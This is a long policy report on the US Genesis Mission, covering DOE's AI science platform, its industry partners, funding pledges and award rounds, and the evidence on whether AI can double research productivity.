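DOE launched the project in October 2025, a month before Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission. Lockwood puts the project's share of a December 2025 funding package at $40 million. At the July summit, DOE opened it to the first outside teams, from 342 organizations, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

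It is less clear how much of the cloud those teams can use. The parts DOE offers them include the Model Access Gateway, where a researcher picks a commercial AI model and gets a key to use it without waiting for a purchase order. But the project's home page, the Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*, still describes what the platform will do "once deployed" and says that science teams are using early prototypes. The project's product catalog has a page for a service that would run trained models, American Science Cloud's *AmSC Inference Engine*, but in place of a description it has the word "Placeholder" and the status "TBD". That page also has a link for the teams DOE chose in July, so it still had no description after the launch.

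### Models and agents

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, is the cloud's counterpart for AI models and data. It is a group of laboratories, separate from the Genesis Mission Consortium of companies and other partners. According to Lockwood, DOE gave it $30 million in the same package. In its list of the mission's programs, DOE describes ModCon as a source of tools and services that help research teams build better models and get reproducible results. Since this is more a support service than a finished product, it is hard to say when ModCon would count as running.

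DOE is also developing its own open-weight foundation models for science, which anyone will be able to download and adapt. It launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August 2026 to produce them. The first, Genesis-Science-1, was still in development with the company Arcee when Gil described it in a late-summer DOE newsletter. He invited companies and universities to contribute data and tests.

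For now, researchers who want a strong general model on the platform will mostly use one from a commercial laboratory. DOE adds things that an ordinary subscriber lacks, such as data from its own laboratories and agents that can set up simulations. The model connects to these through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for letting AI models operate other software, and teams can add their own tools.

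DOE has some early results from this kind of work, though they come from its own newsletter. At the SLAC laboratory in California, scientists use agents and a "digital twin", a computer model that tracks a real machine, to adjust a particle accelerator. DOE reports that the twin now makes predictions more than a million times faster, and that operators can customize the beam much more quickly. The million-fold speedup is for one calculation, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the science goes.

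### One material through the closed loop

The mission's most ambitious idea is to join models, simulations and robots in loops, where the result of each experiment helps choose the next one. Spears calls these "closed, self-reinforcing loops". Designing new materials this way is one of the mission's official challenges.

Suppose a team wants a solid that lets lithium move through it easily, for a safer battery. The numbers here are invented, but the steps are the usual ones:

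1. **Propose.** An AI model that has learned from known compounds suggests 10,000 new ones and predicts how well each would conduct lithium.
2. **Screen.** A supercomputer simulates the best 500. It calculates whether the atoms would hold together in that arrangement and how easily lithium would move between them. Forty pass.
3. **Make.** In an automated laboratory, robots weigh and mix powders for the 40, heat them in a furnace, and use X-rays to check which compound actually formed.
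4. **Measure.** Instruments test how well each sample conducts.
5. **Retrain.** The team adds all 40 results to the model's training data, including the failures, and starts again.

Suppose 15 of the 40 contain a lot of sulfur, and all 15 conduct far worse than the model predicted. After retraining, the model should give similar compounds lower scores, so the next batch will contain fewer of them. Scientists rarely publish failures like these, which is one reason a model trained only on published papers can score compounds too highly. The team should also make a few compounds whose predicted scores are very uncertain, even if those scores are mediocre, because the results improve the model most.

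The loop can go wrong at the third step. If the furnace produces a different compound than planned and the software misreads the X-rays, the model will learn from a false result. The slowest step also limits the loop's speed. Cutting the simulation from a week to an hour helps a great deal, but each round still takes at least a day if the furnace needs that long.

The best equipment for each step may be at different laboratories. The simulation might run at Oak Ridge while the X-ray source is at Berkeley, so the loop depends on the logins and data formats that the American Science Cloud is supposed to standardize.

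Parts of such loops already exist. Berkeley Lab is helping to build SYNAPS-I, an AI system that should cut the analysis of X-ray and neutron experiments from months to almost no time. At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, scientists are combining AI-designed biological molecules with closed-loop laboratories to extract critical minerals. The traditional process takes more than 500 chemical steps, and DOE says the new one could "potentially" take fewer than five. So far, the AI has helped them discover two molecules that capture terbium, a rare earth element, but they are still far from a working process with so few steps.

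A national network of automated laboratories is still a plan. Scientists could run experiments in these laboratories from anywhere in the country. In July the White House made the network one of the mission's challenges and assigned it to DOE, the health department, NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. DOE's review of existing robotic laboratories was due the day of the announcement.

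### Companies and the consortium

DOE cannot build all of this alone because private companies make the chips and the strongest AI models. In December 2025, 24 organizations signed what ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, calls collaboration agreements. The order suggests several ways to turn these agreements into projects. One is a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a laboratory and a company work on a problem together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company.

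DOE then created the Genesis Mission Consortium, which is open to companies, universities, nonprofits and philanthropies. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million in computing credits, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that the figure had reached $2.4 billion by October 8. Contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

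DOE's short public description of the consortium covers who can join and what the group is for, but not how members make decisions. The American Science Cloud has a more definite structure. Its slides show a Science Council of laboratory scientists and an Industry Council of ten companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD. Several of them sell the kind of equipment and services the cloud needs, so their advice is useful, but they also have an interest in what DOE buys.

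In return, DOE offers the companies the chance to test their products on extremely demanding scientific problems, design new products with its researchers, and turn trials into "sustainable offerings", according to the cloud's home page. A company that does well could gain a long-term customer.

### How the challenge list grew

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that DOE named three broad goals at the launch: energy dominance, discovery science and national security. The order narrowed these to six priority fields: manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors. DOE's first 26 challenges stayed close to its own work. Scientific American (2026) counted seven that dealt with nuclear weapons and national security, in keeping with DOE's role looking after the country's nuclear warheads since the 1970s.

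By July 22 the list had grown to 33 challenges and covered the work of many other agencies. The White House described 18 of them in its announcement. DOE shares 12 of those with at least one other agency, five belong to DOE alone, and one belongs to the Department of the Interior.

In many of the shared challenges, another agency provides the data and DOE provides the computers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, will combine its health records with genetic data from the Million Veteran Program and use DOE's supercomputers to train models that detect disease earlier. NASA will do something similar with its archive of observations from telescopes and spacecraft.

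The order says that participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research on the challenges, but only as far as their budgets, their missions and the law allow. DOE must also review the list of challenges every year, so a challenge could later be removed.

### Gil's "Internet of Science"

In an interview with Zhang for the mission's first anniversary, Gil described his vision as an "Internet of Science". The phrase fits the design of the American Science Cloud. The internet linked the existing networks of universities, companies and governments through common technical rules, while their owners kept control. Gil's platform would do the same for laboratories, so that a scientist at one could use the computers, data and instruments of another while each institution kept control of its own.

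The Department of Energy must vet every user of the platform, unlike the internet, which almost anyone can join. The department promises to open only "parts" of the platform to qualified researchers and companies.

### Storage, secrecy and ownership

Most practical objections to the platform are about data. In *Data Challenges Facing the Genesis Mission*, Ian Foster (2026) argues that the difficulties come less from models and chips than from the everyday work of sharing data among institutions that need to trust each other. Foster wrote this for Globus, which provides software for moving research data, so he has a stake in the argument, but the laboratories' long struggle with logins suggests that he is right.

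The simplest problem is the size of the data. NASA's part of the mission involves more than 150 petabytes. Copying that over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection running nonstop at full speed would take about 139 days, and DOE would have to pay to store the second copy. Leaving large archives where they are and sending the analysis to them usually makes more sense. The cloud's design allows for this, but every archive then needs computers nearby and someone to describe the data in a standard way. Trump asked DOE to find existing storage for the mission and to plan for standardizing data.

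Secrecy is harder to engineer around, because the platform has to serve both weapons designers and university biologists. DOE plans to separate them, with the American Science Cloud handling open science while the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, develops AI for classified work. Models can move fairly easily from the open side to the classified side, but moving them the other way is risky because a model trained on classified data might reveal some of it in its answers. Lessons from the weapons laboratories may therefore never reach the shared platform. Open data can also become sensitive when an AI system combines it in new ways. LawAI wants the government to update its oversight of research that could be used for harm as well as good, since AI, large datasets and automated laboratories will speed up that research.

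Giving companies access to the government's scientific data may be unfair to taxpayers, who paid for it, because a company could train a commercial model on the data and sell them the result. The order requires partnerships to "maximize public benefit", but does not specify whether a company must share its model, pay for the data or offer the government a discount. It leaves those terms to the secretary's policies and to individual agreements. Companies, meanwhile, worry that their own data will leak to competitors through a shared system, and the order promises to protect trade secrets.

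The last problem is that many laboratory instruments come with the manufacturer's own file formats and software, which may not accept commands from an outside program. An AI agent cannot run a closed loop if a person has to click a button on the microscope and export the results by hand. DOE can require open interfaces when it buys new equipment, but replacing or adapting the old instruments would be slow and expensive. The review of robotic laboratories due in July was supposed to cover the technical standards those laboratories would need.

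## How much money is there, and who gets it?

Federal agencies pledged more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission in July 2026, but the White House did not say how much each one pledged. The main pledges that agencies announced themselves add up to about $3.6 billion. Much of that pays for research the agencies were already doing or planning, and at least $1.3 billion was for a fiscal year that Congress had not yet funded. DOE's call for proposals, which produced the mission's first 278 projects, was for $293.76 million.

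### The $5 billion by agency

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, made the biggest pledge. According to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), the department was "on track" to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Congress had not passed the 2027 spending bills when the department announced this, so the larger sum was only a plan.

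The department has given a cost for one part of its pledge, the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing system it is developing with Lawrence Livermore. *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative*, an article on the Pennsylvania local news site MyChesCo, puts the cost at $30 million in 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027, together 12 percent of the $1.5 billion. The department also said it was "aligning" its research funding in biomanufacturing, health and biosecurity with the mission, which suggests that a good part of the $1.5 billion would have gone to similar work anyway.

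NIH pledged more than $1.2 billion. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, described this in NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) as "obligated FY26 and planned FY27 funding aligned to these challenge areas". An agency obligates money when it makes a legally binding commitment, such as awarding a grant, so the total includes commitments NIH had already made that fit the mission's challenges. Bhattacharya did not say how much of the $1.2 billion fell in each year. He also promised new funding opportunities but listed them separately.

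NSF pledged $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories, over $80 million for data infrastructure, and up to $100 million for datasets that AI models can learn from. The agency's acting head, Brian Stone, announced the funding in *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone*. The datasets should work much like the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

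Of the $400 million, NSF is paying $380 million and the Astera Institute, a philanthropy, is adding about $20 million. The plan for the laboratories predates the Genesis Mission. *NSF Launches AI-Enabled Programmable Cloud Laboratories Initiative* (Edwards, 2025) reported in August 2025, more than three months before Trump's order, that NSF would spend up to $100 million on them. NSF later committed nearly four times that much, so this is one of the few pledges where an agency clearly expanded a program, though it is harder to tell whether it did so because of the mission.

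NASA's pledge is the vaguest. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, estimated that the agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years, AIP reported. In its own announcement, NASA gave no figure and said it was still "exploring" how its data and expertise could help.

DOE is providing over $250 million from its budget for research awards. The table sorts the pledges by whether Congress had provided the money and whether the work was new.

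| Agency | Amount | Period | Status in July 2026 | New or existing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | Partly existing programs |
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Planned, not appropriated | Partly existing programs |
| NIH | Over $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Part appropriated, part planned | Mostly existing or planned research |
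| NSF (laboratories) | $380 million | Four years | Winners chosen | Larger version of a 2025 program |
| NSF (data infrastructure) | Over $80 million | Not stated | Winners chosen | Unclear |
| NSF (datasets) | Up to $100 million | Not stated | Open for proposals | New call |
| DOE | Over $250 million | Mainly fiscal 2026 | Appropriated | New projects, mostly from existing budgets |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "Next few years" | Estimate | Unclear |

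The items come to about $3.6 billion. Defense and NIH account for three-quarters of it, and DOE for only about 7 percent.

These announcements leave roughly $1.4 billion unexplained. Some of it may come from smaller contributors. Science Societies, which represents agronomists and crop and soil scientists, names the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency among the agencies behind the $5 billion. The White House may also have included $320 million that DOE awarded in December 2025. Agencies are also contributing datasets and access to their facilities, and the White House did not say whether it had put a dollar value on those. Without a published breakdown, it is also possible that two agencies counted the same project.

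The missing breakdown has already caused mistakes. Skinner (2026), in a roundup of the July announcements, wrote that DOE's 278 awards were "sharing up to $5 billion". That would average about $18 million each, but most projects were supposed to get less than $1 million.

### How it compares with all federal research

The $5 billion would be 2.5 percent of the roughly $200 billion the government spends on research each year, but agencies will not spend it all at once. Spread over two years, it would be 1.25 percent of annual research spending. Spread over four years, the length of NSF's laboratory awards, it would be about 0.6 percent. DOE's call for proposals comes to about 0.15 percent of one year's research spending.

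Those percentages are also too high as a measure of how much money has changed purpose, because they include the NIH grants and Defense programs that would have existed without the mission. The announcements do not give enough detail to calculate the true figure.

### What companies are adding

Private contributions are separate from the $5 billion. The consortium's $800 million contribution in July was partly in kind. AIP reports that Google's share, for example, was $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* reports that IBM offered up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers over five years. DOE also chose IBM to lead one of the 278 projects.

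Wilkinson reported that by late November industry's commitments had reached $2.5 billion and the consortium had grown from about 40 organizations to around 70. The commitments are nominally about half the size of the federal money, but the two are hard to add together. A research team can use credits to train a model but not to pay a graduate student. Companies also probably value their credits at the prices they charge customers, which may be well above what the computing costs them.

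### How DOE's call for proposals worked

The Department of Energy (DOE) opened the call on March 17, 2026. DOE's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), which set the rules, says the $293.76 million came from "prior and current fiscal year funds", meaning money Congress had already provided. Six DOE offices took part, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and critical minerals. Applicants could choose among 21 topics, each with narrower focus areas such as AI-driven chemical manufacturing.

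The Department of Energy (DOE) offered awards in two sizes. A Phase I team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. It has to build a working research process that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives a real advantage. After six months, DOE decides whether the project can compete for Phase II. According to DOE's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), only "a small fraction" of Phase I teams will win a Phase II award, and the other projects will end.

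Phase II projects last three years and get about three to five times as much per year as Phase I. Phase I awards range from about $667,000 a year (the smallest is $500,000 for nine months) to $1 million a year. A Phase II award should therefore be about $2 million to $5 million a year, or $6 million to $15 million in total, although DOE allows budgets outside that range. Teams that had already done the equivalent of Phase I could apply for Phase II directly.

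Phase I applicants had only six weeks to find partners and write a proposal. The original call set a December 17, 2026 deadline for Phase I winners to apply for Phase II, less than five months after DOE announced the winners on July 22. Many teams will have to apply with very early results.

**Who could apply.** Universities, DOE's national laboratories, companies and most nonprofits could lead a team. Foreign institutions and other federal agencies could join one but not lead it. Each institution could lead only one application per focus area, and each scientist could lead only one in total. Lead scientists did not have to be American citizens, but they needed a permanent or indefinitely renewable job at the institution, which excluded postdoctoral fellows on fixed terms.

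Applicants had to form teams. A Phase I team needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories and DOE user facilities; companies; and universities, nonprofits and others. Two universities alone could not qualify, because they belonged to the same group. A Phase II team had to include a company and either a national laboratory or a user facility. DOE "strongly encouraged" these larger teams to include a university but did not require it. Partners did not need to receive any DOE money, as long as they contributed ideas to the research.

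**Cost share.** Companies had to pay at least 20 percent of the cost of their own research, and at least half the cost of demonstrating or commercializing a technology. They could not use other federal money to pay their share. Universities and national laboratories usually did not have to pay anything. DOE also expected a project's companies together to receive no more than about 20 percent of its requested budget.

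DOE chose reviewers for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest, and could draw them from inside or outside the government. They judged scientific merit first, then the research plan, the team and the budget. For applied projects, they also considered whether the result could become a commercial product. For basic research, they also asked how well the proposal achieved "AI advantage", so an otherwise strong proposal that barely used AI would have done poorly.

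A DOE official, not the reviewers, made the final choice and could also consider the department's priorities, the balance among its programs and whether a project would strengthen ties between laboratories, universities and industry. In April, DOE added the availability of computing power to that list. A separate review looked for foreign government influence, and applicants could not appeal its outcome.

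DOE funds winners outside the government's laboratories through "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that avoid many of the standard rules, instead of ordinary grants. Under one type, DOE pays only when a team reaches an agreed milestone, and under the other, it reimburses the team's costs, much as a grant would. National laboratories get their money through their existing contracts with DOE.

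### Who won in July

DOE received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278, a success rate of under 6 percent. The winning teams include 342 institutions. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists them by type:

- 157 companies
- 142 universities
- 16 national laboratories
- 13 nonprofit organizations
- 14 other institutions

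Companies are the largest group, but they lead only 19 projects. The rules probably explain much of this. Every Phase II team needed a company, and many Phase I teams would have found one useful, but the limit on companies' funding gave them less reason to lead. Sixteen of DOE's 17 national laboratories are taking part, so the laboratories competed mostly over which of them would lead each project.

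Universities lead about 60 percent of the projects, but they may be getting much less than 60 percent of the money. One Phase II award can be worth more than 20 Phase I awards, and the largest, $60 million for Prometheus, is worth at least 80. AIP noted that the Prometheus award accounts for about a fifth of the total DOE announced for the 278 projects.

Prometheus aims to halve both the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News. Idaho National Laboratory leads the three-year project, which will get $60 million, four times what DOE had said was the top of the usual range. The team has also raised more than $200 million in cost share from industry and $30 million in private capital, The Next Web reported. If those commitments hold, private money will cover nearly four-fifths of the project.

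*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the $320 million DOE awarded in December 2025 also went largely to national laboratories. That money paid for the American Science Cloud and the ModCon model consortium. Across both rounds, the laboratories have probably received more of DOE's Genesis money than universities have, even though universities lead more projects.

### The October awards

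On October 8, DOE announced 12 more Phase II awards, worth $159 million. They average about $13 million, near the top of the usual range. Universities lead at least six of them. MIT will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics, Harvard will work on correcting errors in quantum computers, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems leads a project to build a digital twin of SPARC, its demonstration fusion device.

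DOE also announced six Phase I awards that day and gave the total for the mission's first year as 297 projects, one more than the sum of 278 and 18. DOE did not explain the difference in its announcement. It may have added a project between July and October, or counted one differently.

The gap in the dollar figures is larger. Prometheus and the 12 October awards come to $219 million. If the remaining 277 July projects and the six new Phase I projects each got only the $500,000 minimum, they would add $141.5 million, bringing the total to about $360 million. The original call offered $293.76 million. DOE may have found extra money, or it could be planning to pay for the later years of its three-year projects out of future budgets. It had warned applicants that funding in future years would depend on Congress, so part of the money it has awarded may not have been appropriated yet.

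### Is DOE taking money from other research?

Some researchers worry that DOE is paying for the mission by cutting its ordinary grants. *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* (Griffin, 2026), a commercial blog post for grant applicants, said in April that DOE was moving nearly 10 percent of its Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget into the Genesis Mission. The office is the main source of DOE's grants for basic research.

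That number looks too high for the awards DOE had announced by then. Ten percent would be about $840 million, but the December package and the March call totaled about $614 million, some of which came from other DOE offices.

Better evidence supports the more general point that most of the money is not new. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the science policy think tank IFP, found that most of the money in the same two rounds came from DOE's regular annual appropriations, including efforts that the Office of Science was already funding, or from money that national laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. Some also came from the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) likewise traces the December awards to that law and "other DOE appropriations".

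Gil rejects the accusation, as Zhang reported in November.

He and IFP could both be right, because using existing money does not always take it away from someone. Suppose DOE had already planned to spend $1 million on an AI model for designing alloys, and then called it a Genesis project. No other scientist would lose anything, but the mission would not have added anything either. If DOE instead spent $1 million on a new AI project without a budget increase, it would have $1 million less for everything else. The money from the 2025 law is different because Congress provided it on top of the regular budget.

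DOE chose its 278 projects through a new competition, so they were probably not all existing work that had been renamed. They could plausibly have displaced some ordinary grants, though nobody has shown how much. Comparing the Office of Science's ordinary grants by field in fiscal 2025 and 2026 would help answer that, but imperfectly, because some scientists who lost ordinary funding may have won Genesis awards for closely related work.

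Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at OSTP under President Biden, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the mission should be one part of the government's research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work, and that cuts elsewhere could hold science back.

### What Congress may provide for 2027

Gil agrees that the mission needs more money. He told Wilkinson in November that it was having less impact than it should because it lacked funding. He described the mission as a decade-long effort that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He said he had been lobbying both parties for months with briefings and demonstrations.

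Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request. The Senate draft would limit funding for Genesis work to about $467.8 million, less than 40 percent of that amount. The two figures do not cover exactly the same things, since the request was for DOE's AI and quantum office and the Senate's limit applies to three DOE offices.

Congress has not enacted either figure. The current stopgap funds DOE and its laboratories at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, and lawmakers have less than two weeks after their Thanksgiving break to reach a deal. Without a deal by then, they will need another stopgap to avoid a lapse in DOE's funding.

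The Senate's amount would be enough to keep the existing large projects going. Prometheus and the 12 October awards will cost about $73 million a year if DOE spreads the payments evenly. But the same budget may also have to cover the platform, Phase II awards for the best of the current Phase I teams, and the second competition DOE has promised for fiscal 2027.

The Defense Department has pledged $1.3 billion for 2027, nearly three times the Senate's limit for DOE that year. If neither amount changes, the military will pay for much more of the Genesis Mission than DOE, which runs it.

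## Has research slowed, and can AI double its output?

The Genesis Mission aims to double the "productivity and impact" of American research within a decade. DOE does not appear to have published a baseline for either, or a way to measure them. There is good evidence that some kinds of technological progress take far more researchers than they used to, but the evidence that science has become less original is weaker. AI already seems to help scientists write more papers, but it is harder to tell whether it helps them make more discoveries.

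### A target without a baseline

The doubling target comes from DOE's descriptions of the mission, and Kratsios repeats it in the Golden Age report. Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, contains no such target. It says only that the mission will "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research.

Gil has said he wants to double the output of the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. That is much more R&D than DOE controls. Kratsios puts companies' research spending at around $700 billion a year, so most of the doubling would have to happen inside companies. The $5 billion that agencies pledged in July is about 0.5% of $1 trillion.

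The order requires DOE's annual report to the president to cover outcomes such as "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The first report was due on November 24, 2026. That day DOE issued a public fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The first-year milestones at the top of it describe the size of the effort rather than its results. They are mostly counts of projects, institutions, agencies and companies' contributions, plus the new supercomputer, Lux.

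DOE's laboratories seem to expect more of applicants. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) appear to list "Grand promises without quantitative Phase I baselines" as a fault in proposals. IFP made a similar complaint about DOE itself before the July awards. It wanted DOE to choose a handful of priorities with measurable outcomes, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26. It cited the nuclear energy challenge as a good example because DOE had set numerical targets for it, the halving of time and cost that Prometheus is aiming for. DOE has since added challenges instead of cutting them.

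A DOE advisory panel has proposed targets for particular fields. *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fusion pilot plant by 2035. For permanent magnets, it proposes cutting the number of experiments tenfold and automating 75 percent of routine experimental cycles. Anyone can check whether a fusion plant exists in 2035, but there is no sensible way to combine a fusion plant and a better magnet into a national figure for productivity.

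### What a doubling would take

Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Productivity is output divided by input, so output must grow faster than that if spending rises. If the country's research budget grew by 3 percent a year after inflation, output would have to grow by about 10.4 percent a year and would end the decade at 2.7 times its starting level.

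The answer also depends on what counts as output. Suppose a medical laboratory has the same budget in 2035 as in 2025:

| Output per year | 2025 | 2035 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 200 | 400 | 7.2% |
| Patents | 20 | 26 | 2.7% |
| Approved drugs | 2 | 2 | 0% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because AI can speed up writing much more than clinical trials. DOE could call this laboratory a success by counting papers, even if patients got new drugs no sooner.

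Kratsios warns that once AI can produce plausible research in bulk, papers and citations will become "gameable targets". Yet the order requires DOE to report "publications", among other outcomes.

Impact is even harder to measure by the deadline. Kratsios says a new material can take around 20 years to go from the laboratory into use. If the mission produces an excellent battery material in 2030, its effect on the economy may not show up until well after 2035. DOE will probably have to rely on early signs, such as how long a team takes to find and confirm a promising material.

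### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The mission's supporters want a doubling partly because they think research has slowed. Kratsios relies heavily on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They defined research productivity as the rate of technological improvement divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of their data each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Productivity in chip research therefore fell by about 7 percent a year. To meet the Genesis target, it would have to grow by 7 percent a year instead.

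They also found that research on crops grew by a factor of 3 to 25 after 1969, depending on the measure, while yields kept improving at about the same rate. Across the American economy, they estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

One objection to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is that it measures improvement in percentages. Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity has soared. Percentages are still a reasonable choice for economists, who measure growth in living standards that way, but a decline in percentage terms doesn't show that today's engineers achieve less.

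*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge. It followed the patents of American companies over more than four decades and found that patents per researcher had gone up. The link between patents and company growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting had declined. This suggests that something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, though, since companies also file them for legal reasons.

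For medicine, Kratsios cites "Eroom's law", which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors) spelled backward. It describes how the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of roughly eightyfold. At that rate, doubling the number would only return it to its level about nine years earlier. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Ringel and colleagues including Jack Scannell, who had named the law, reported that the decline stopped around 2010. Kratsios leaves this out. He also says that drug approvals have "flatlined", but the Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024.

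### Is science less disruptive?

Kratsios's other main source is *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from −1 to 1 based on how later authors cited them. A paper scores high if later authors cite it without the older work it built on, which suggests it replaced that work, and low if they cite both. James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, for example, scores as disruptive. The average score for papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

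Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, concluded that bad data could account for the reported decline. A paper with no references gets the maximum disruptiveness score, because it has no references for later papers to cite alongside it. The databases listed many old papers as having no references, though most of them had some. As record-keeping improved, these false maximum scores became rarer and the average fell.

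Park's team replied in 2025 that scores still fell substantially after they removed the papers with no references. The decline may therefore be real, but it is probably smaller than the original figure. Authors also list many more references now than they did in 1945, so they are more likely to cite a paper and its predecessors together.

The original study also found that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. This fits Kratsios's statement that breakthroughs "arrive no faster" than they did generations ago.

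If research has slowed, the remedy depends on the cause. Kratsios mostly blames institutions, which is why he wants to change how agencies award grants. He concedes that a slowdown in mature fields may be inevitable once scientists have made the easy discoveries, but says that this intuition "has repeatedly been proven wrong". His examples are a professor who told the young Max Planck that physics was nearly complete, and 19th-century doctors who thought surgery had little left to achieve. They were wrong, but a field can have many discoveries left and still need more people and money for each one. Bloom's team measured how much research is now needed to make progress, and its figures are consistent with both institutional problems and a shortage of easy discoveries.

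### What AI does to scientists' output

The largest study so far, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2026), used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But as AI spread, the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

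The threefold difference is a poor estimate of how much AI raises a given scientist's output. Scientists with large teams, good data and plenty of money were probably more likely to use AI, and would have published more anyway. Also, most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images, rather than chatbots or agents.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of chatbots. They studied about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and estimated from the wording when authors began writing with AI. They then compared these authors with similar ones who had not started. AI users posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on the field and the author's background. The gains were largest for some scientists in Asia, which makes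 sense if AI mainly helps people write in English.

Those results are less encouraging about quality. Complex writing used to be a sign of a stronger paper, but among papers written with AI it was a sign of a weaker one. But AI users also cited a wider range of earlier work, which is some evidence against narrowing. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a scientist can use a chatbot to read more widely and still choose a research topic that suits machine learning.

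Neither study covers agents that help run experiments, which is what DOE is building. In 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data in a paper that had seemed to fill part of this gap, and it asked for the paper to be withdrawn. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, had reported that AI helped a company's scientists discover 44 percent more materials.

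The time experiments take limits how much AI can raise research output by speeding up other work. Suppose a study takes ten months, with four for reading, analysis and writing and six in the laboratory. If AI eliminated the first four months, the study would still take six, and the team could do about 67 percent more studies a year. To double its output, the team would also have to shorten the laboratory work to five months. Kratsios makes the same point when he writes that cells divide "on their own schedule". This limit is a good argument for DOE's interest in robotic laboratories, though robots can't make cells divide faster.

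The mission could also make the narrowing worse. Kratsios says the best problems for today's AI have a huge number of possible answers, plenty of structured data and a clear measure of progress. Choosing such problems is sensible for a program that needs results, but it favors fields that already have good data. IFP warned that AI will not speed up every field equally and said DOE should keep funding basic research outside the challenges. *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* (Duraisamy, 2026) describes a related concern among some scientists at the February meeting about a mismatch between the mission's concrete milestones and scientific problems that call for exploration.

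### More papers, less progress?

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could slow science down. They point out that the number of papers published each year has grown enormously since 1900, while progress has been steady at best, which they call the "production-progress paradox". If science were limited by the number of papers written, this growth should have sped it up. They say using AI to produce more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the tollbooth.

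Kapoor and Narayanan think the bottleneck in science is checking results, absorbing them and changing direction when a theory is wrong, and that more papers make each of those tasks harder. Scientists may also use AI to make accurate predictions from a mistaken theory, which gives them less reason to abandon it. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that researchers often misuse machine learning and report results that look better than they are.

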